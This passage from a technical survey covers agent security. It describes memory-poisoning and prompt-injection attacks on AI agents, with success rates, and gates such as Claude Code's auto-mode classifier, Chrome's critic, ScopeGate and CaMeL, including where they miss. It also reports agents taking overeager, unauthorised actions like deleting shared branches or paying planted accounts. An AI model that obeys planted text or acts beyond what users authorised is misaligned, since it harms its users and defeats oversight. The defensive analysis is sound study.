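The cosine is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. Neither the memory's author nor the new task's tier affects the score. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that convincing hostile text can therefore rank as highly as a genuine memory.

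Some agents then give the memory more authority by putting it in the system prompt. Hermes, one of two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, copies its memory there at the start of each session, so a sentence saved from a stranger's email can end up next to the developer's instructions.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what determines the content:

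| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Example at the building firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | That text | An email asks the assistant to remember a new contact address |
| System instructions | Material that seems to fit a standing rule, such as to save relevant information | The model's judgement | The assistant decides that a supplier's new bank details are worth keeping |
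| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The model's summary | The summary of Monday's mail includes the new bank details |
| Experience into procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | The assistant saves the steps it took to change a supplier's account |

The last channel can turn a single mistake into a habit. If the assistant once changed an account number without a phone call and nothing went wrong at the time, it may save those steps as the normal way to handle such requests. Agents that revise their own procedures treat each run without an error as confirmation, and later steps may depend on the bad one.

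The researchers tested attacks through these channels on Hermes and another agent, OpenClaw. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases. In each, the agent does an ordinary task with material that contains a planted instruction, and a judge model then checks whether the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the agent's memory. On average, the judge found it there in 34.25% of cases for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes.

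OpenClaw and Hermes differed most on plausible false statements that contained no instruction, such as an invented company policy. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of them and Hermes saved 64.50%. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from the software around it. Hermes has a much more permissive rule about what to save, and it compacts its memory sooner. Other models may behave differently. For email, Slack and web pages, the test also supplied the hostile text directly, without a tool call.

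### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues studied a delayed version of the attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document that the user shares with an assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The attacker can't see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations.

The study measured three stages separately:

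1. **Insertion:** 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal tested whether an assistant would save the false memory. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was to change what an agent does with its tools.
2. **Retrieval:** For 400 of the goals, the researchers placed the false memory among harmless ones and started a new session without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the memory and half were not.
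3. **Action:** When the memory was in the context, a judge model decided whether it had changed the assistant's answer or led the agent to perform, or attempt, the attacker's action.

When assistants wrote their own memories, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories aimed at its answers and 91.5% of those aimed at its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. For memories aimed at actions, a retriever based on a small language model returned the memory in 94–98% of related sessions across six models, but in 13–18% of unrelated ones. Once the memory was in the context of a related task, the agents acted on it in 60–89% of cases.

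Inserting a false memory was usually harder when a separate model managed the memory, because the false statement first had to appear in the assistant's reply. But the difficulty depended on the managing model. In a smaller test, given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. Operators have a reason to use a cheap model for this routine job, but the memories it saves can affect what a much stronger model does later.

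The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the false memory in 24 cases. They chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

### From stage rates to a complete attack

An attack succeeds only if it passes all three stages. Its overall rate is the product of the stage rates, provided that each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before:

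complete attacks = insertion × retrieval × action

Pulipaka and colleagues report all three rates for GPT-5.5 with the same attack and the same retriever. For memories aimed at the agent's actions and later requests on a related subject:

79.0% × 98.7% × 83.3% = 65.0%

For unrelated requests:

85.0% × 20.0% × 11.8% = 2.0%

Insertion was slightly more successful in the second case, but the complete attack was over 30 times less successful. Each group had 100 cases, so the rates translate into simple counts:

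| GPT-5.5 | Saved | Also retrieved | Also acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions, related request | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Agent's actions, unrelated request | 85 | 17 | 2 |
| Assistant's answers, related request | 100 | 95 | 58 |
| Assistant's answers, unrelated request | 100 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the assistant saved every false memory, but none had any effect. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only three of the memories aimed at its actions, so the complete attack succeeded 3% of the time, even though the model retrieved and acted on all three when the request was related.

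A change at one stage can alter how often the whole attack succeeds. GPT-5.5 carried out the attacker's action in 2% of unrelated cases, but in 11% when the software put every memory in the context, as some products do. The agent's design can also make a large difference. Dash and colleagues found that, for one class of attack, OpenClaw and Hermes saved the planted text at similar rates, 67.89% and 76.00%. When the text was saved, it influenced a later session in 13.79% of cases for OpenClaw and 92.76% for Hermes, which gives overall rates of about 9% and 71%.

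These rates are for a single later request. An agent that handles hundreds of requests is likely to receive a related one eventually, so a memory that fails at first may still succeed later.

### Five memory systems over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through long sequences of tasks. The benchmark has 155 sequences, called trajectories, each 3 to 60 sessions long and built from AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a memory that already holds dozens of harmless conversations.

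The attacker's text appears once, in a tool result, usually in the first session. Each session starts with a fresh context, so the text can influence later sessions only through memory. The attacker's goals include getting the model to transfer $10 to a particular account and to recommend a particular hotel.

The table gives results for sequences within one domain, using GPT-5.6 Luna and attack text that the researchers had tuned to each memory system:

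| Memory system | What it stores and returns | Runs where it saved the text | Later tasks where it retrieved the text | Later tasks that met the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes about whole sessions | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | Full sessions and a network of facts, but returns only the facts | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always in the context, plus searchable archives | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% |
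| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from each session | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts with links to the full sessions behind them | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% |

The last two columns count every later task, including those in runs where the system saved nothing. The final column is therefore already the overall rate, and it would be a mistake to multiply the columns together.

Graphiti always saved the attacker's text but seldom returned it. In one banking run, it stored the attacker's exact words in the session but retrieved facts that omitted them. With Memora, retrieving a harmless fact could also bring back hostile text from the session linked to that fact. Results also depended on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, the attacker's goal was met in 48.7% of later tasks for Memora and 0.3% for Graphiti.

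Planted text could also multiply, because when an agent followed it, the record of that session could become a new memory with the same instruction. In 37–63% of the later tasks where the tuned text reappeared, the context included at least one of these new memories. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories may make an instruction look like an established practice.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held the earlier conversations, because the planted text had to compete with more material. The share of affected tasks then ranged from zero for Letta to 5.3% for Memora. But 45.2% of Memora's runs had at least one affected task, which is the more relevant figure for an operator worried about a single bad transfer.

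### False facts in ordinary email

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a setting similar to the building firm's. An office assistant reads incoming emails and calendar invitations and saves information from them. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant sends the message to the attacker. The attacker's other goals included leaking private information and getting the assistant to take actions that the user had not allowed.

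Across five memory designs and four models, about 98% of the attacks got into memory. The agents then acted on the false information in about 60% of cases on average. One design, ExpeL, was less vulnerable because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts. When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the emails written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite information.

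Their defence, AM-Sentry, checks information before saving it and again when retrieving it. In the strictest version, a model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on seven points, with higher scores being safer. The software rejects a memory immediately if it scores below 0.6 on whether it could do harm. Otherwise, it combines the other six scores:

*F* = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (contradiction + instruction + verifiability + usefulness) / 4

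It rejects anything with *F* below 0.4. A second model then checks for signs that the first was manipulated. The source counts for only 30% of *F*, so a memory from a completely untrusted sender could still score up to 0.7. The decision therefore depends largely on how a model rates the text.

The strictest saving rules let in an average of 15% of the malicious memories with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. Adding the check at retrieval reduced complete attacks to below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama.

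In the tests, the defence made most models only slightly less useful. With the A-MEM design, answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and the strictest rules or the retrieval check lowered most models' scores by 0.01 to 0.04. Llama's score fell more because it also blocked legitimate memories, and ExpeL tended to get worse as the rules became stricter. But the agents had to remember only 32 invented events from one working week, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. Both safety and usefulness could be quite different in real work over several months.

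### What each remedy gives up

The firm could keep a separate memory store for each risk tier, so that the mail-reading agent can't write to the payment agent's memory. This follows the strict version of the Biba model. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, all domains shared one memory, and planted text affected tasks outside its target domain in four of the five systems. Separate stores would prevent this spread between domains, but most of the affected tasks were in the target domain, where separating memory by domain wouldn't help.

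Separation also keeps the payment agent from seeing information it needs to pay the correct amount. If the timber merchant emails to say that it has reduced an invoice because some boards were damaged, the payment agent won't know and may pay too much. If someone lets the mail agent pass on such messages, the firm has to decide which to accept, and the mail agent's work can again influence payments.

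**Stored sources.** Software can save the origin of each memory and give less weight to entries from outsiders. The origin should come from the software, since *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that a confident false statement can earn a high trust score from its wording alone. That paper proposes taking the lower of two scores:

trust = min(source, content)

Good wording then can't give a memory more authority than its source has. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies a similar principle to summaries, so that an agent can't give outside text more authority by rewriting it. SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, keeps its labels between sessions.

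In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of agents with limited memory, injection succeeded about 80% of the time without a source check and never with one. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the check rated every planted entry below its trust threshold. The check was less effective when attackers forged the origin of an entry. The timber merchant's hijacked mailbox poses a similar problem, because the email really does come from the merchant's account.

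Ranking by source can also hide useful memories. In a 120-question test in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the ranking excluded every memory needed for the answers, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The paper suggests reserving some space for untrusted memories instead of lowering their scores, but does not build such a system.

**Review before saving.** Checking each memory before saving it works best when the text looks like a command. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of the more obvious attacks but only 42.5% of the plausible ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, a screen blocked none of 360 false memories. A human reviewer would often be in the same position as the clerk who approved the false account number.

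A simpler rule is to save only what the user directly asks the agent to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues gave assistants detailed instructions to do this, which reduced GPT-5.5's insertion rate for action goals from 91.5% to 2.0%, and the assistants still saved what users asked them to. However, attacks adapted to the instructions succeeded more often, reaching 37.5% for Kimi K2.6. The rule also stops an agent from saving anything from documents on its own, so users have to notice and repeat whatever they want it to remember.

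**Expiry.** Deleting old memories limits how long a false one can do harm. In four of the five systems run on MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, planted text affected fewer tasks as sessions passed. With Letta, whose core memory is always in the context, the share of tasks affected stayed at around 15% after more than 30 sessions. *Forget to Improve* evicts entries selectively, and the presence of planted entries fell to a fifth within three rounds while genuine ones remained.

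A fixed time limit can't remove false memories while keeping all the useful ones. The firm's false number was used in a payment after only four days, but the firm needs to keep a supplier's details for months if that supplier delivers twice a year. A time limit can also leave copies behind. If an agent acts on a memory and records what it did, the new entry starts with a new date, so the software would have to delete entries based on the original along with it.

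The strictest remedy is to keep memory from influencing payments, deletions and other high-risk actions at all. A memory, like an email, can supply a false reason to pay as well as false payment details, so the software would have to start the high-risk step in a context without memories and take every value from a verified record. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a looser restriction, in which memories keep their sources and a gate uses those sources to decide whether a high-risk action is authorised.

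This loses much of the benefit of memory. A clerk who asks the assistant to pay the timber merchant "the usual way" would have to explain what that means. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* makes a similar objection to an earlier defence, under which legitimate information from untrusted sources could not affect sensitive actions.

A compromise is to store in memory where the agent can find a value, but not the value itself. The assistant could remember that the merchant prefers bank transfers and that its details are on the firm's verified list, without remembering the account number. If an email gives a new account, the assistant could remember to ask the clerk to call the merchant.

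## Gates that judge each proposed action

Misleading text can reach an agent through an email, a summary, another agent or a memory, but it usually does harm only when the agent acts on it. A gate that looks at the proposed tool call, and often at the user's request, can therefore work regardless of how the text reached the agent. Anthropic and Google use models as gates, while other operators rely on people or fixed rules.

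### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time many stopped paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. It sorts actions into three tiers:

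1. Reading and searching run without review, as do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

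The classifier has more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logs. It also treats anything the agent chose on its own, rather than at the user's request, as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person.

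Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. The classifier can also stop an action caused by a prompt injection, since it judges the action regardless of its cause.

### What the classifier can and can't see

In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results because hostile text enters through them.

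Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions for an agent to send a project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier receives the agent's proposed command but never the file. It can still block the command, because the command would send passwords to an outside address and the user didn't ask for that.

Hiding the results from the classifier also hides where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because hiding the results makes the classifier more resistant to injection. At the building firm, a classifier of this kind would receive the clerk's request and the proposed payment to an account number, but not the email that supplied the number.

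Hostile text can influence the classifier indirectly, because the agent writes its tool calls after reading that text. Auto mode therefore also scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection attempt. The classifier also reviews each delegated task before the sub-agent starts, because the sub-agent will treat the task as a user's request.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, perhaps because the longer record gave more weight to the agent's own account of events. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

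### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocked, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it let through.

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
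| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. To see why an operator might accept this, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop 93 of the 100 dangerous ones, but also about 8,500 harmless ones. The full classifier would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones.

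The 17% rate is about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A better tier scheme wouldn't have helped, since the classifier had already identified the action as serious.

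Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the exact target or scope unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs or restart services. They vary in how explicit they are, how many targets they cover and how much is at stake.

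In one version, the user says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Jobs with similar names belong to other people or other tickets, and the agent must leave them alone. Fixed rules determine which targets each request authorises.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the authorised targets. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

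| Actions | Total | Unsafe actions allowed | False-negative rate | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 93 | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 |

The file edits made up 36.8% of all actions. Auto mode let them run because it treats edits inside a project as routine, but some files in these test projects held live operational records, so editing them could do serious harm. The classifier also allowed most of the unsafe actions it did review.

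The stakes affected how often the classifier blocked actions more than how well it chose which ones to block. Between the low-risk and high-risk versions, the false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

The 81.0% rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests contain different kinds of dangerous action. In ordinary work, a dangerous action often looks unlike the request, as when an agent asked to fix a bug publishes a private file. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong actions may be the same command with a different job name. A gate needs information about who owns each job to tell them apart, but the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that contain it. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that checking authorisation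 properly would require reasoning about the state of the environment.

An operator shouldn't expect either rate to hold for its own agents. The test used one model, invented tasks and one run per request, and it deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. But vague requests such as "deal with the old ones" are common at work, and a firm whose staff often make them may get worse results than Anthropic's figures suggest.

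### Changes since the spring

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default way to run Claude Code. The change applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026), and by November to every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor (*Permission modes*, Anthropic's Claude Code documentation). Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default classifier, and in many sessions the review of actions now runs on Anthropic's servers.

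Some of the changes give the classifier facts it used to lack. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work in a project, the software checks whether there is any and reports what it finds to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, which would be relevant to leaks like the one through GitHub's workflow. Since ordinary software collects these facts, the classifier can use them without reading a stranger's text. Operators can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier. For example, a note could identify who owns a computing job, but copying the result into the note word for word would expose the classifier to any hostile text in it.

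The rules on consent are stricter too. To clear a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval normally covers only one action. For some actions, including sending secrets to an outside service, approval isn't enough, and the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for instance by writing "don't push". But the classifier has to find that message at each check, and compaction may have removed it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

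Auto mode still has the design features that mattered most in AmPermBench. Edits in the working folder still skip the classifier, except edits to a list of protected files, many of which control other software. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier still leave out tool results. Ji and colleagues tested the April version, so their figures can't show how the current one would perform, but the documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

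### People as gates

A classifier's error rate means little unless it is compared with that of the human reviewer it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

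The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both gates would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Their errors therefore overlapped with the classifier's, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the combined gate's safety. The testers also became less careful as they saw more requests, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

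Anthropic designed the study and used it to justify making its own product the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad approval. The result is good evidence that people who face a long series of routine requests often approve dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence about an expert who reviews a single change to an important system and has time to investigate. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic comparing auto mode with "the average human reviewer", and the evidence supports little more than that comparison. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

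Claude Code's users may also pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They reject 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Part of this difference may arise because users also reject safe plans, for reasons such as taste. Still, it suggests that an operator may get better human judgement by asking fewer, more substantial questions.

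Apart from attack tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, Anthropic's safety evidence comes from real sessions that its monitoring had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

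The study's dangerous commands were also recognisable as dangerous from their text. A payment to a false account number looks like any other payment, so we can't infer from the testers' 13.6% or the classifier's 89% how often a gate would catch one. The building firm's clerk could at least have called the merchant, which a person can't do if they only read a prompt and click.

### Chrome's critic and origin sets

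Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can click, type and move between websites for its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gate similar to Anthropic's. One model reads web pages and plans the next action, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic approves or rejects it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and can try again, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

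Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. Browsers already keep sites apart by origin, which is roughly a site's address, so that one site can't read another's data. An agent that works across several sites could carry data between them and defeat this protection. The design therefore gives each task two sets of origins:

- **Read-only origins** can supply content to the agent, but the agent can't click or type on them.
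- **Read-writable origins** can supply content and also receive the agent's clicks and text.

The planner can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task, again without reading untrusted pages. If a page contains an advertisement from an unrelated origin, the browser can hide it from the model. This keeps some low-trust text out of the context, which a gate on the final action can't do. Chrome's first version, however, tracked only the read-writable set.

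The third safeguard is confirmation by the user. The agent must ask before visiting any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", a weaker promise because it depends partly on a model recognising when to do so. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) still presents the critic, the limits on origins and human approval as the three main parts of the design, and says that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action.

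These measures should work well against an agent that opens an unrelated site or does something the user never mentioned. The timber merchant's fraudulent email would be a harder case. If the clerk asked the agent to pay the invoice, the firm's mail and its bank would both be relevant origins, and filling in a payment form would serve the request. Chrome would still ask the clerk to approve the payment, but the clerk would have to notice that the account number was new.

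### Per-call authorization with ScopeGate

Fixed rules for authorizing each call can check that number without judging whether the payment seems reasonable. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers decide which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks each call's values against a policy and refuses calls that fail.

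ScopeGate adds this step between the model and its tools, with no language model involved in the decision. For a tool *t* with arguments *x*, it allows the call only if all of these conditions hold:

- *t* is in the policy
- *x*ₖ ∈ *A*ₖ for every restricted argument *k*, where *A*ₖ is the list of permitted values
- 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling, if the tool moves money
- trusted software has supplied a unique key, if the tool requires one

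The key prevents the same payment from running twice if an agent repeats a call. ScopeGate runs the checks in this order and stops at the first failure. Any error during a check also counts as a refusal.

Suppose the building firm's policy covers paying invoices and changing bank details, sets a ceiling of £10,000, and lists the accounts that the clerk has confirmed by telephone:

| Check | Paying £8,400 to the confirmed account | Changing the merchant's account to the criminal's |
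|---|---|---|
| Is the tool in the policy? | Yes | Yes |
| Are all restricted values on their lists? | Yes | No, so ScopeGate refuses the call |
| Is the amount within the ceiling? | Yes | Not reached |
| Is there a unique key? | Yes | Not reached |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

If the assistant proposed paying the criminal directly, without first changing the account details, the same check would refuse the payment. A persuasive email would not change the result, because the gate does not use the agent's reasons. The firm would also need to link each account to its supplier, because the list shows only that an account belongs to some supplier.

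Mellafe Zuvic sent the same unauthorised change of account through LangChain's default route and through ScopeGate. LangChain applied the change to a simulated payment service, but ScopeGate refused it. In further tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared unauthorised calls. These calls had exposed a flaw in how an earlier version of ScopeGate checked amounts, which Mellafe Zuvic fixed.

An attacking model then had 40 attempts and could read the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

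Another test, which resembled the building firm's fraud, used a message that imitated business email compromise. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air both attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate refused every attempt, so no simulated money went to the wrong account.

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in its main test of false alarms. Even if those calls were typical of real work, a sample that small is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 26%. The author tested his own system and says the results are limited to these attacks and this number of attempts.

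The ban on model output covers the whole policy, not only its lists, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule that permits it. The firm therefore couldn't ask its assistant to compile the list of accounts from old invoices. The policy must also stay unchanged throughout a conversation. If the timber merchant does change banks, a person has to confirm the new account and add it to the list before a later session can use it. That confirmation is a genuine endorsement, but the assistant can't complete the change by itself.

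### What the action doesn't reveal

A written list works when the operator knows the permitted values in advance, but less well when the correct value depends on a document the agent has yet to read. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) examines a banking task from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. The benchmark can also plant an instruction in the notice to redirect a different payment to an attacker. The legitimate and hostile calls use the same tool and differ only in their arguments.

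Sharma and colleagues asked several gates about the correct rent and some wrong amounts, whether or not an agent would have proposed them. In Progent and AC4A, a model writes a policy for the task, and software enforces it. In Permission Assistant and auto mode, a model judges each call. The table gives some of the results:

| Gate | Model | 1,200 (correct) | 0 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
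| AC4A | Sonnet 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AC4A | Haiku 4.5 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Permission Assistant | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Auto mode | Sonnet 5 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

In AC4A, a model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything hostile. The policy still allowed every amount with one model and no amount with the other, so keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy doesn't guarantee a good policy.

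Auto mode and Permission Assistant gave the right answers, but neither had read the notice. They may have refused the wrong amounts only because nobody pays a rent of zero or 0.01. A mistaken rent of 1,300 would be a harder test because it is as plausible as the correct one. ScopeGate would also have difficulty with it, since a ceiling of 1,500 would allow all of these amounts, and a list containing only 1,200 would require someone to read the notice first.

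A command's effects may also be hard to predict from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to clean and rebuild a project. The instruction deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in the second project defines "clean" differently.

The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe twin. The request and command were identical in both, and only the code behind the command differed. A model that approved or blocked commands after reading the whole conversation still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model first predicted each command's effects, fewer tasks ended in harm, but the approving model blocked just as many safe twins.

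Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and reports which files it changed and which connections it tried to make. Given this report, the same model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. They also ran auto mode on the dangerous tasks, with a GPT model as the classifier instead of an Anthropic model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier.

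A trial run is possible only if the software can undo it. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't take back an email or a bank transfer, so it disconnects the trial copy from the network. Even a perfect preview would not have protected the building firm, because it would have shown £8,400 going from the firm to the account in its supplier file, just as it would for a legitimate payment. To distinguish the two, a gate would need information showing that the account number came from an email and that nobody had confirmed it with the merchant.

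## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A gate examines an action after untrusted text has influenced the model that proposed it. Another approach keeps such text away from the planner, the model instance that chooses the actions. A second instance reads the text but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in it reaches only a model that can't carry it out.

### The Dual LLM pattern

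Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes material between them and executes the actions. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

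1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. It then asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model uses only the names of these variables and never sees their contents, a technique known as variable passing. It must not see the summary either, because the quarantined model may have copied a hostile instruction into it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then show the answer to the privileged model after checking that it is one of those categories.

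Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary shown to the user could also trick them into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so anyone who can tamper with the notes can replace it with their own. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without reading any hostile text.

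### CaMeL, step by step

The same researchers designed CaMeL, published in 2025, to address this weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
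2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address, and its output must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which is an untrusted source.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't one of them, it can ask the user.

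CaMeL attaches tags, which it calls capabilities, to values. These tags record where a piece of data came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave a program permission to use a file.

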